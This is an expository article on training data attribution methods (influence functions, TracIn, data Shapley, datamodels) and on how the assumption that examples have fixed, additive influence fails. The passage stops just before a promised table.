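# The assumption that a training example has a fixed influence, and what fails when it does not

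## What an influence score says and what it takes for granted

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples the model learned from, such as labelled images or passages of text. The behaviour might be an error, such as misclassifying a digit or getting a date wrong, or an unexpectedly good test result. An attribution method gives each training example an influence score, a number for how much that example contributed to the behaviour.

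In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worried that a single outlier could tilt a regression line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces today's methods to that work. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied one of the statisticians' tools, the influence function, to neural networks. It estimates what removing an example would do without retraining the model.

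*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks any influence score into three choices: the behaviour to explain, the unit of training data to credit, and the measure that connects the two. The behaviour is usually reduced to a single number, called the target. This is often the loss on one test example, which measures how wrong the model is on that example. The unit is usually one training example, but it can be as small as a token (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a whole dataset. The choice of measure introduces the assumptions.

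### The effect of leaving one example out

The plainest measure compares two training runs, one with the example and one without it. Write D for the full training set and f(S) for the target after training on some subset S of D. The function f covers the whole pipeline, which *MAGIC* (2025) splits into choosing the data, running the learning algorithm and evaluating the model that comes out. Let larger values of f always be better, so that when the target is a loss, f is the loss with a minus sign in front. The leave-one-out effect of example i is then

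f(D) − f(D without i)

For a loss, this equals the loss without the example minus the loss with it. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, and Hammoudeh and Lowd both use this order. From here on, a positive score means that the example helped and a negative score means that it hurt. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead subtract the measurement without the example from the measurement with it, so a helpful example gets a negative score when the measurement is a loss. Anyone who compares scores from two papers has to check the sign convention first.

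K and Søgaard give a small example. A second-hand shop has four chairs, weighing 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and standing 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A straight line fitted to all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the lightest chair, the other three lie exactly on a line, and the prediction rises to 100 cm. Suppose the 10 kg chair really is 100 cm tall and the target is the squared error. The error is about 23 with the lightest chair in the data and 0 without it, so that chair's leave-one-out effect is 0 − 23 = −23, which means that including it made this prediction worse.

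Refitting a line is quick, but a neural network has to be trained n + 1 times to measure the leave-one-out effects of n examples. Most methods therefore estimate the effect, or a related quantity, from gradients or from fewer training runs. The output has the same form in either case. *TRAK* (2023) defines a data attribution method as a function that takes an example of interest and a training set and returns one real number per training example. The definition doesn't include the random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the seed can all change an example's influence significantly, but they treat these as fixed and leave them out of the notation.

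### What the model was like when the example arrived

Following a training run shows why those omissions matter. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts by setting them to random values. The seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines these values and often how the data is shuffled. At each training step, the optimiser takes a small group of examples, called a batch, computes which change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in that direction. The data order is the sequence in which examples reach the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developer saves during training.

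The model state is the set of parameter values at one moment of this process. When a batch holds a single example i, one step of plain gradient descent is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t))

where θ(t) is the state before the step, η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. The gradient on the right depends on θ(t). What example i does to the model therefore depends on the state it meets, and that state depends on the seed and on every example that came earlier. If the model already handles examples like i well, the gradient is small and the step barely moves anything. The same example might have moved the parameters a long way a thousand steps before. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* makes this complaint about influence functions: the 2024 paper objects that they look only at the final model and so miss how each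 example changed it during training.

Because initial values and batches are random, two training runs on identical data generally produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the outcome of training is better thought of as a random variable than as a fixed result. In the formulas here, f(S) is the target in a run with one particular seed and data order, unless described as an average over runs.

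### The two parts of the assumption

K and Søgaard argued in 2021 that the literature had wrongly treated an example's influence as independent of the model state and of the other examples. They had found that influence scores for small image classifiers changed with the seed, the data order and the batch size.

State independence is the assumption that a training example has the same influence at every model state, whether early or late in a run or in runs with different seeds.

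Additivity is the assumption that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of the effects of its members. In symbols, there is a baseline b and a fixed score aᵢ for each example such that, for every subset S,

f(S) = b + the sum of aᵢ over all i in S

In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) find this second assumption, additivity, in influence functions and in TracIn, a method that credits an example with the changes in test loss at the steps that use it. Together, state independence and additivity make up the fixed-influence assumption.

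The two parts are related but not the same. Suppose every step on example i changed the target by the same amount from any state, and each example got the same number of steps whatever else was in the data. The final target would then be the starting value plus a sum of fixed amounts, which is additivity. The reverse does not follow, because the target could be a perfect sum of scores within each seed while the scores differ between seeds. Someone who tests only one part can easily miss a failure of the other.

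Fixed scores greatly reduce the number of values needed to describe how the training data affect the target. A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and a complete description needs a value for each. For twenty examples, that is more than a million values. If additivity holds, twenty-one are enough, one score for each example plus the baseline. A user can compute them once, sort the scores, and add them up for any group without training another model.

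The assumption often enters through that reuse. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove that any predictor that adds up a fixed list of scores gives each example the same effect in every context, however sophisticated the method that produced the list. They also note that the proof does not apply if someone recomputes the scores after every change to the training set, because the same example can then get a different score each time. So an influence function that is harmless as a local estimate for one model can mislead if its scores are treated as permanent properties of the data.

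### Interaction

A sum goes wrong when examples interact. Take two examples i and j and a set S that contains neither. Their interaction in the context of S is

f(S with both) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S with neither)

This is the joint effect of adding the pair, less the sum of the effects of adding each alone. The same four terms also group as

[f(S with both) − f(S with j)] − [f(S with i) − f(S with neither)]

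Each bracket is a marginal effect of i, the change in the target when i is added to a given set. That set contains j in the first bracket but not in the second, so the interaction is how much the presence of j changes the marginal effect of i.

Additivity holds exactly when every example has the same marginal effect in every context. If f(S) is a baseline plus fixed scores, then adding i to any set changes f by aᵢ. Conversely, suppose adding i always changes f by aᵢ. Then starting with no examples and adding the members of S one at a time gives the baseline plus the sum of their scores. Since an interaction is a difference between two marginal effects, additivity is also equivalent to every interaction being zero in every context. Functions with this property are called modular. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (Bach, 2011) proves the general result that they are the only set functions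 that are sums over the members of a set.

Guu and colleagues illustrate how training examples interact through the model's state. Suppose two examples each halve the test loss whenever the model trains on them, and the loss starts at 100. Whichever comes first lowers the loss from 100 to 50, and the other lowers it from 50 to 25, because there is less loss left to remove. Other examples usually affect an example's influence in this way, by changing the state the model is in when it learns that example.

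Examples in the same batch can also interact within a single step. The optimiser adds their gradients, so the parameter update is a sum of their contributions, but the target is generally a nonlinear function of the parameters, so their effects on it need not add up. *GRASP* (2026) derives a lower bound on how much one combined step improves the target, and the bound includes a penalty for every pair of examples whose updates point in a similar direction.

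K and Søgaard give an example of what a fixed score can miss. A classifier separates two kinds of points with a boundary, and two triangles of the same colour, close together, hold part of that boundary in place. Removing either triangle hardly moves the boundary, because the other still supports it, but removing both changes it completely. Each triangle therefore has a leave-one-out effect near zero and would rank at the bottom of a list of scores, even though the boundary depends on the pair. K and Søgaard stress that this happens even for convex problems, where training has an optimal solution to find, so the random seed is not the cause and averaging scores over many runs would not fix it.

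Redundancy of this sort gives a negative interaction. The opposite case is complementarity, where examples are useful only together. Heidari and colleagues describe a question that a model can answer only if its training data contain every fact the answer needs. If the answer needs two facts, neither helps without the other. The table compares these cases with a pair that does not interact. The values of f are invented for all but the halving pair.

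| Pair of examples | f with neither | f with one | f with both | Interaction | Sum of the two leave-one-out effects | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each halves the loss | −100 | −50 | −25 | −25 | 50 | 75 |
| Either supports the boundary | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both facts needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |

In every row, the effect of removing both examples equals the sum of their leave-one-out effects minus the interaction. Adding up leave-one-out effects therefore understates the importance of redundant examples and overstates that of complementary ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint influence of a group of related examples is often larger than the sum of their individual influences, which is the pattern redundancy produces.

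Whether two things interact also depends on what else is present. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives the example of milk and lemon, which do not affect each other's value on their own but become substitutes once there is tea, since nobody wants both in the same cup. Training data can behave the same way. If a question needs three facts, the first two show no interaction while the third is missing, and a strong positive one once it is present. Finding that two examples are independent in one training set therefore does not show that they are independent in another.

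### Decisions that lean on fixed scores

Attribution is now used well beyond research into model behaviour, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists data governance, auditing, pricing and debugging among its uses. Explaining an output by showing its top-scoring examples assumes that those examples would matter in much the same way if the run had gone differently or their near-duplicates had been absent. K and Søgaard note that when scores are used to find mislabelled or harmful data, the flagged examples have to be harmful to other models as well. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) objects that selecting training data by keeping the highest scorers does not account for interactions and over-counts near-duplicates. Paying contributors according to their scores assumes that the worth of one person's data does not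 depend on what everyone else supplied, yet under a leave-one-out rule two people who supply the same indispensable data could both receive nothing.

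## Finding which assumptions a scoring method makes

The fixed-influence assumption can come from the mathematics used to compute the scores or from the way a person uses them. Ranking examples by their effect on one target only requires their separate effects to be in the right order. Adding scores to estimate a group's effect requires additivity, and reusing scores for a new run requires state independence. Influence functions, TracIn and data Shapley each build in a different part of the fixed-influence assumption.

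### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average training loss

R(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

The derivation by Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gives example i a little extra weight ε. Let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + ε · ℓᵢ(θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, so θ̂(−1/n) is the model retrained without it. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

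∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The same gradient moves the minimum much further in a nearly flat direction than in a sharply curved one, where moving the parameters quickly raises the loss on the other examples.

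Up to this point the calculation is exact. Two approximations turn it into a score. The parameter linearisation treats θ̂(ε) as a straight line and follows it from 0 to −1/n:

θ̂(−1/n) − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

The target linearisation treats the test loss L as a straight-line function of the parameters, so that its change is ∇L(θ̂) times the change in the parameters. Together they give

score of i = (1/n) · ∇L(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

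As before, a helpful example has a positive score. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign and no 1/n because it gives the effect of adding weight to an example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out the sign flip in *Under the Influence* and use the positive form.

The four chairs in the second-hand shop show how much error the approximations can introduce. The target is again the squared error in the predicted height of a 10 kg chair whose true height is 100 cm.

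| Chair removed | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | −22.8 | −0.6 |
| 8.5 kg | −10.3 | −8.4 |
| 9 kg | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 9.5 kg | +18.5 | +9.6 |

A least-squares line meets every condition of the derivation, yet the estimate for the lightest chair is too small by a factor of more than 35, and sorting by the estimates would put the wrong chair first as the most harmful. Most of the error comes from the parameter linearisation. The lightest chair is far from the others and pulls the line almost through itself, so its own error is tiny, and so is its gradient. It also supplies most of the curvature that fixes the slope, and H still includes that curvature when the formula estimates the effect of removing the chair. The formula therefore predicts that the height estimate will rise by 0.07 cm, when it actually rises by 4.8 cm. The target linearisation overestimates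 the effect, giving −46 even with the correct 4.8 cm put into it, which is twice the true effect.

When there are many training examples, each usually supplies only a small part of the curvature. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and removed the 500 most influential images, one at a time. The predicted and measured changes in loss matched closely.

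### Additivity comes from stopping at first order

To score a group, give every example its own change in weight, ε₁ to εₙ. To first order, the test loss then changes by

−[ε₁ · ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ₁ + … + εₙ · ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₙ]

with H and all the gradients taken at θ̂. Setting the weight change to −1/n for the members of the group and to zero for everyone else leaves the sum of the members' scores. An interaction between examples i and j would show up in a term containing the product εᵢεⱼ. Such terms are second-order, and a first-order expansion drops them. Additivity is thus a by-product of where the expansion stops, and nobody has to check the data for interactions to get it.

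The missing products come from both linearisations. Removing j changes the curvature of the training loss, which changes how the parameters respond to removing i. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add second-order terms to account for this. The test loss is also nonlinear in the parameters, so two equal shifts in the same direction do not have twice the effect of one. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) instead expands the test loss to second order and derives a formula for each pair of examples.

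By a rough count, the omitted cross terms grow relative to the first-order total as a larger fraction of the data is removed. If individual scores are of order 1/n, the first-order total for a group of k examples is at most of order k/n, while the group has roughly k² cross terms, each of order 1/n². Removing the two lightest of the four chairs removes half the data. The remaining two still predict exactly 100 cm, so the joint effect is −22.8, whereas the two leave-one-out effects add up to −33.1 and the two influence estimates to about −9.

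Koh and Liang described influence functions as measures of local change that depend on the model not changing too much, rather than as fixed properties. They called the effect of a whole subpopulation of patients an open question. Adding up the scores of 10,000 examples goes beyond what the derivation supports.

The case for adding scores is weaker still when gradients are rescaled. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones don't dominate the ranking. This turns the score into a cosine similarity, which may improve a search for relevant examples but no longer estimates a change in loss. A sum of such scores therefore has no clear meaning as the effect of a group of examples.

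### Where neural networks depart from the derivation

The derivation requires a unique minimum, an invertible Hessian, training that reaches the minimum, and a result that does not depend on the order of the data. Linear regression usually meets all four conditions, as does logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. A neural network usually meets them too if only its last layer is trained, with the same penalty, because that training is logistic regression. Networks with trainable hidden layers generally fail all four.

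Koh and Liang assume that the training loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, so that it has a single minimum. A network with hidden units cannot have a unique minimum in any useful sense, because swapping two of those units along with their connections changes the parameters but leaves the predictions the same.

The inverse Hessian fails for a related reason. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the formula divides by a curvature of zero. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) treats this as normal for deep networks and replaces the Hessian with an average over nearby parameter settings. The curvature can also be negative when training has stopped on a slope or at a saddle point instead of at a minimum.

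The derivation assumes convergence when it sets ∇R(θ̂) to zero. In practice, developers stop training when the model is good enough. Koh and Liang's own convolutional network had not converged after 500,000 steps.

The formula doesn't include data order, because a strictly convex loss has the same minimum whatever path training takes to it. A deep network's final state does depend on data order, but the formula uses only that final state.

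The usual fix is damping. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the standard version, which replaces the Hessian H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to H that never has negative curvature, and λI adds the same small positive curvature in every direction, so the sum always has an inverse. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), this substitution tends to work well in practice.

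Damping also changes what is being estimated, because the added curvature penalizes moving away from the current parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues note that earlier work found such fixes shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. If λ is very large, the inverse is almost the same in every direction, and the ranking depends only on the product of the training and test gradients.

Koh and Liang tested a damped version on a network with 2,616 parameters. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn, trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, and measured the change in loss. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86. This result supports using influence functions to predict what happens near one trained model, but it provides little evidence about a model trained from new random values.

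### TracIn keeps exact accounts of one run

TracIn avoids the Hessian and the need for convergence by watching the training run itself. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, first define an ideal version in which each step uses one example:

TracIn score of i = the sum of [L(θ(t)) − L(θ(t+1))] over all steps t that use i

Every step belongs to one example. When the scores of all the examples are added up, each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and the last:

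sum of all scores = L(θ(0)) − L(θ(T))

TracIn's total is exact for any network, convex or not. However, it accounts for the loss only in the training run that took place, whereas additivity is a claim about runs on every other subset of the training data.

The two examples each halve the loss, which starts at 100. TracIn gives the first example, A, a score of 50 and the second, B, a score of 25, which correctly add up to the total reduction of 75. Without A, however, B would reduce the loss from 100 to 50, so removing A would raise the final loss by 25, not 50. Swapping the order would swap the scores, although the two examples are interchangeable.

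The practical versions need further approximations. With a batch of b examples, there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among them, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate it with gradients:

score of i ≈ the sum of (η/b) · ∇L(θ(t)) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t)) over all steps t whose batch contains i

For a small digit classifier, this estimate, totalled over each batch, had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at that step. The first-order approximation of a single step can be very good even when the scores are of little use for predicting the effects of retraining. The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, find that using it to score examples for a model trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum between steps, is a major source of error in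 methods that follow the training run.

Since few developers save every model state, the version people actually run uses a handful of checkpoints θ₁ to θₖ:

score of i = η₁ · ∇L(θ₁) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ₁) + … + ηₖ · ∇L(θₖ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)

The formula evaluates every example at the same few checkpoints, regardless of when the example appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement in one respect, because the exact order of examples would differ in another run anyway. They also note that the formula can score an example that was never in the training set, by estimating what it would have done at each checkpoint. Such a score can't be a record of what the example did.

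Both versions compute influence afresh at each state, so neither assumes it stays the same. Pruthi and colleagues did not set out to predict leave-one-out effects, and they considered comparison with those effects inferior when the data contain near-copies. Someone makes the fixed-influence assumption when they read the total as the amount the loss would rise if the example were removed.

### The additive assumption hidden in TracIn

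Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined what happens when TracIn's sum is used as a prediction about retraining. Suppose example i gets extra weight ε throughout training. The TracIn approach takes the derivative of the final parameters with respect to ε to be

−[the sum of η(t) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t)) over all steps]

Each term is the direct push that the example gives at one step. Schioppa and colleagues observed that a change at a single step would then produce a single term, as though the later steps carried on unaffected. In reality each later step starts from a shifted state and computes a different gradient. Writing r(t) for the derivative of the parameters at step t, they proved that the correct expression has a second part:

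−[the sum of η(t) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t))] − [the sum of η(t) · H(t) · r(t)]

where H(t) is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The extra part carries earlier shifts forward, and computing it is the basis of unrolling. In the halving example, the missing effect is the change in B's step when A is gone: B then removes 50 instead of 25. When Schioppa and colleagues retrained BERT, a language model, with slightly changed weights on some examples, leaving the extra part out added error for all but the smallest change they tried.

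They proved that the influence function formula does not require a convex loss, although non-convexity is commonly seen as the most serious violation of its assumptions because no large network has a convex loss. If the gradient at θ̂ is zero and the Hessian there is invertible, a small change in the training examples' weights produces a nearby point where the gradient of the new loss is also zero, and the formula gives the direction to that point. If θ̂ was a strict local minimum, so is the new point for a small enough change. Other minima elsewhere don't affect the result, because it depends only on the loss near θ̂.

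Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach a compatible result by a different method. Under certain assumptions, influence functions emerge as the limit of unrolling over a long training run, and this result also doesn't require convexity. On this reading, influence functions help describe how the distribution of trained models shifts when the data change.

An invertible Hessian is still a requirement. Schioppa and colleagues report that most of its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its main directions, cluster near zero. In their image classifier, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, and reasonable damping was around 0.0001, far too little to make it positive. They avoid the problem by keeping only the directions with the strongest curvature and holding the parameters fixed in the others.

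The obstacle they could not remove is that retraining need not arrive at the nearby point. Let s be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. They proved that training with and without a weight change of size ε leads to parameters no further apart than

C · ε · s · (1 + exp(2 · A · s))

where C and A are constants that depend on the loss. An upper bound that grows exponentially could simply be too pessimistic, so they measured the distance. They took BERT and an image classifier partway through training and continued with extra weight on 16 examples, keeping the batches and random settings identical. The distance did grow exponentially with s, quickly at first and then more slowly. A straight-line approximation in ε cannot hold for long under those conditions, even when randomness plays no part.

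The scores lost accuracy as a result. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in test loss was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the image classifier, TracIn's correlation peaked at about 0.3 and declined more slowly. For a different image model, the correlation reached a higher peak before it also declined.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that these scores predict the effect of a limited amount of further training, and that retraining from scratch is too strict a test of them. They found these short-range predictions useful. In a small test, they matched each of 14 misclassified comments with a high-scoring mislabelled training comment, corrected the training label and continued training. The model then classified the comment correctly after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when the matches were shuffled.

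### Data Shapley averages over contexts

Data Shapley starts from the observation that an example's marginal effect depends on which others are present. Instead of choosing one context, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, average over all of them:

φᵢ = (1/n) · the sum, over every S without i, of [f(S with i) − f(S)] / (number of subsets of the same size as S that leave out i)

The division gives every subset size equal weight. We can get the same number by shuffling the examples, adding them to the training set one at a time, and retraining after each addition. We record how much f changes when i is added, then average that change over all possible shuffles. In each shuffle, the changes from all the examples add up to f(D) − f(no data), so the Shapley values do too.

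Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from conditions for fair valuation. An example that never changes f has zero value, two examples with the same marginal effect in every context have equal value, and an example's value for the sum of two targets is the sum of its values for each. This last condition applies to sums of targets and does not require the effects of examples to add up, so data Shapley permits any kind of interaction between examples.

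The Shapley value then gives each example a single number, which hides how the example's contribution depends on those that came before it. In the pair of triangles that each support the same boundary, a triangle adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In the pair of facts that are useful only together, a fact adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. All four examples therefore have a Shapley value of ½, even though deleting one triangle changes nothing and deleting one fact removes the pair's entire value.

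Giving each person ½ may work well for payment, since two people who supplied the same indispensable data no longer both get zero. But the shares are still not fixed, because each falls to ⅓ if a third person supplies another copy. Adding two of those shares would suggest that removing two copies has an effect of ⅔, when the effect is zero because one copy remains.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an extension, the Shapley interaction index, that measures interactions separately by averaging the four-term interaction over contexts. It gives −1 for the two triangles and +1 for the two facts, but requires one more number for every pair. They add that, for a neural network, f should be an average over seeds and data orders.

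### What the assumption saves

An exact Shapley calculation requires training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a common sampling method needs on the order of n shuffles to converge, and so about n² training runs, or 3.6 billion for 60,000 images. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for attribution, explicitly describes the alternative of estimating the effect of leaving out each example and assuming that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of those estimates.

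Influence functions can score many training examples efficiently because most of the computation depends only on the target. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so inverting it directly is impractical. Koh and Liang instead compute the vector v = H⁻¹∇L(θ̂) by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, without storing the full matrix. Once v is computed for a target, each example's score is (1/n) · v · ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), and a group's score is the sum of its examples' scores. Some methods also store compressed training gradients to reuse for later targets.

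Measuring groups directly soon becomes impractical, even with an efficient design. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Feldman and Zhang that trains thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compares the average loss of models trained with an example to that of models trained without it. With 4,000 models, it can score every image in a set of 60,000. It estimates an expected influence because it averages over contexts and runs. For a given group of ten images, however, about 113 of the 4,000 training subsets would contain all ten, and almost certainly none would exclude all ten. The set also contains 1.8 billion pairs, and far more groups of ten.

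Because of these savings, people add scores even when they know that examples interact. The table shows what each method provides before a user adds any scores together. It includes the linear datamodel, a sum of fixed scores fitted to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. "Additive" means the method itself predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up scores.

| Method | Model state used | Additive? | Order-sensitive? |
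|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | End of one run with the example and one without | No | Yes, unless averaged over runs |
| Influence function | End of one run | Yes, when extended to groups at first order | Only through the final state |
| Ideal TracIn | Every state at which the run uses the example | No; scores add up to the loss change in that run | Yes |
| TracIn with checkpoints | A few saved states | No; adding scores to predict removal is the user's step | Only through the saved states |
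| Data Shapley | Ends of runs on many subsets | No; scores add up to the gain from the full dataset | Yes, unless averaged over runs |
| Linear datamodel | Ends of runs on many subsets | Yes, by construction | Little, if the runs use different orders |

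## Measuring how far a model's output is a sum over its examples

Researchers with enough computing power can test additivity directly by training models on many subsets of the data, fitting a sum of fixed per-example scores to the outputs, and checking how well the sum predicts the outputs of models trained on new subsets. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this on a very large scale in *Datamodels*, and their results are the strongest evidence that a deep network's output can be close to a sum over its training examples.

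### Fitting a sum to retrained models

A datamodel describes one target, such as the output on one test image. To build it, Ilyas and colleagues drew a random subset of the training set, trained a network on it from scratch, and recorded the network's output on the test image. Each run gives one row of data: a 1 or 0 for every training image, showing whether the subset contained it, and the measured output. Writing zᵢ for the 1 or 0 of image i, a linear regression then finds the baseline b and the scores aᵢ that bring

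b + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ

as close as possible to the outputs, in average squared error. This is the formula that defines additivity, but the regression does not require it to hold exactly. The error that remains shows how much the sum misses.

They used the margin as the output: the network's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any wrong label. A positive margin means the network classified the image correctly. Recording only whether it was right or wrong would have discarded information about how confident it was.

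Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the photographs, and reused the same networks for every test image. Training one network took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor. Because a regression with 50,000 unknown scores easily fits noise, they penalised large scores, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A regression on 300,000 networks without the penalty gave worse predictions than one on 10,000 networks with it.

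They then drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margins with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation was above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, some of which are easier than others for every network. A datamodel's baseline captures these differences even if its scores are poor, so the pooled correlation can overstate how well the scores explain changes from one subset to the next. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three images separately and saw a strong linear relationship in each.

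In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues chose groups of 10 to 1,280 training images for each test image by five different rules, such as taking the highest or the lowest scores, and retrained without them. The summed scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured effects on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images, although the regression was fitted only to random subsets. For a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images examined, the scores could be used to find fewer than 40 training images whose removal would make the average network misclassify the test image. The best competing method needed more than 600.

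Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had very little justification for why such a simple function should work for deep networks.

### Newer fits with and without interactions

In work from 2025 and 2026, the sum fits well in some settings and poorly in others. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports a small classification problem in which the output is nearly additive. The correlation with the true leave-one-out effects was 0.98 for scores from a linear fit and 0.97 for influence functions.

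In other experiments, they replaced the sum with a kernel model, which predicts the output for a subset from the outputs of similar subsets and so allows for interactions between examples. The prediction error fell from 4.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.6 to 1.5 on modular arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 result need not conflict with the earlier one, because Zhang and colleagues used their method to predict test loss instead of margins.

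Heidari and colleagues designed a task with strong interactions between groups of training data. Each question chains several additions, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several interchangeable groups teach each addition, so groups are redundant if they teach the same addition and complementary if they teach different ones. For a version with 24 groups, they trained a separate network on each sampled subset and compared several predictors. The first two columns of numbers give each predictor's normalised squared error on new subsets after fitting to 512 or 1,024 observed subsets. The last column gives its error in predicting the effect of removing every group that teaches one required addition.

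| Predictor | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for the joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of fixed scores | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Sum plus all pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Sum plus all pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Sum plus selected pairs and triples | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel model | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

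The tensor network, their own method, stores interactions among many groups in compressed form. Doubling the number of subsets hardly improved the plain sum, which suggests that it was limited by its form rather than by a shortage of training runs.

The gap varied on less artificial tasks. For a language model fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, the sum explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes, the sum with pairs added explained 57%, and a single tensor network explained 67%. For a simple classifier of news articles trained on combinations of ten data groups, the sum had an error of 0.479 when fitted to half of the 1,024 subsets, compared with 0.014 for the best tensor network.

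*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found interactions even among CIFAR-10's training images, using boosted decision trees, which can represent interactions. Some images were redundant, and others were worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

A fitted model that includes interactions does not give each example a single score. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) therefore starts from a particular selection of training data and compares the model's predictions with and without one item, holding the rest fixed.

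### What the fitted scores measure

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out exactly what a linear datamodel captures. Suppose each training example enters the subset independently with probability p. Rescale its 1 or 0 to

uᵢ = (zᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which has mean 0 and variance 1. Any function of subsets, however complicated, then has exactly one expansion of the form

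f(S) = c₀ + the sum of cᵢuᵢ over single examples + the sum of cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ over pairs + terms for triples and larger groups

This is a Fourier expansion. It splits f into parts that are uncorrelated across random subsets, so the variance of f is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except c₀. The best linear fit keeps only c₀ and the single-example terms, which form the degree-one part. Its average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients for pairs and larger groups. This leftover variance measures interaction and is zero only if f is exactly additive.

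Saunshi and colleagues show that the fitted score of example i, cᵢ/√(p(1 − p)), is the example's average marginal effect over the random subsets. A linear datamodel therefore averages over contexts, as data Shapley does, but its contexts all contain about the same fraction of the data.

### Two duplicates

Suppose two training examples are identical, and the output is 1 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Adding one copy changes the output only when the other is missing, which happens with probability 1 − p, so each copy's fitted score is 1 − p.

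When p is 0.5, the output is 0 in a quarter of the subsets and 1 in the rest, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Each copy's 0-or-1 indicator has a variance of 0.25, so the two linear terms together have a variance of 2 × 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.125. The sum explains two thirds of the output's variance, and the interaction explains the rest. The table repeats the calculation for p = 0.9.

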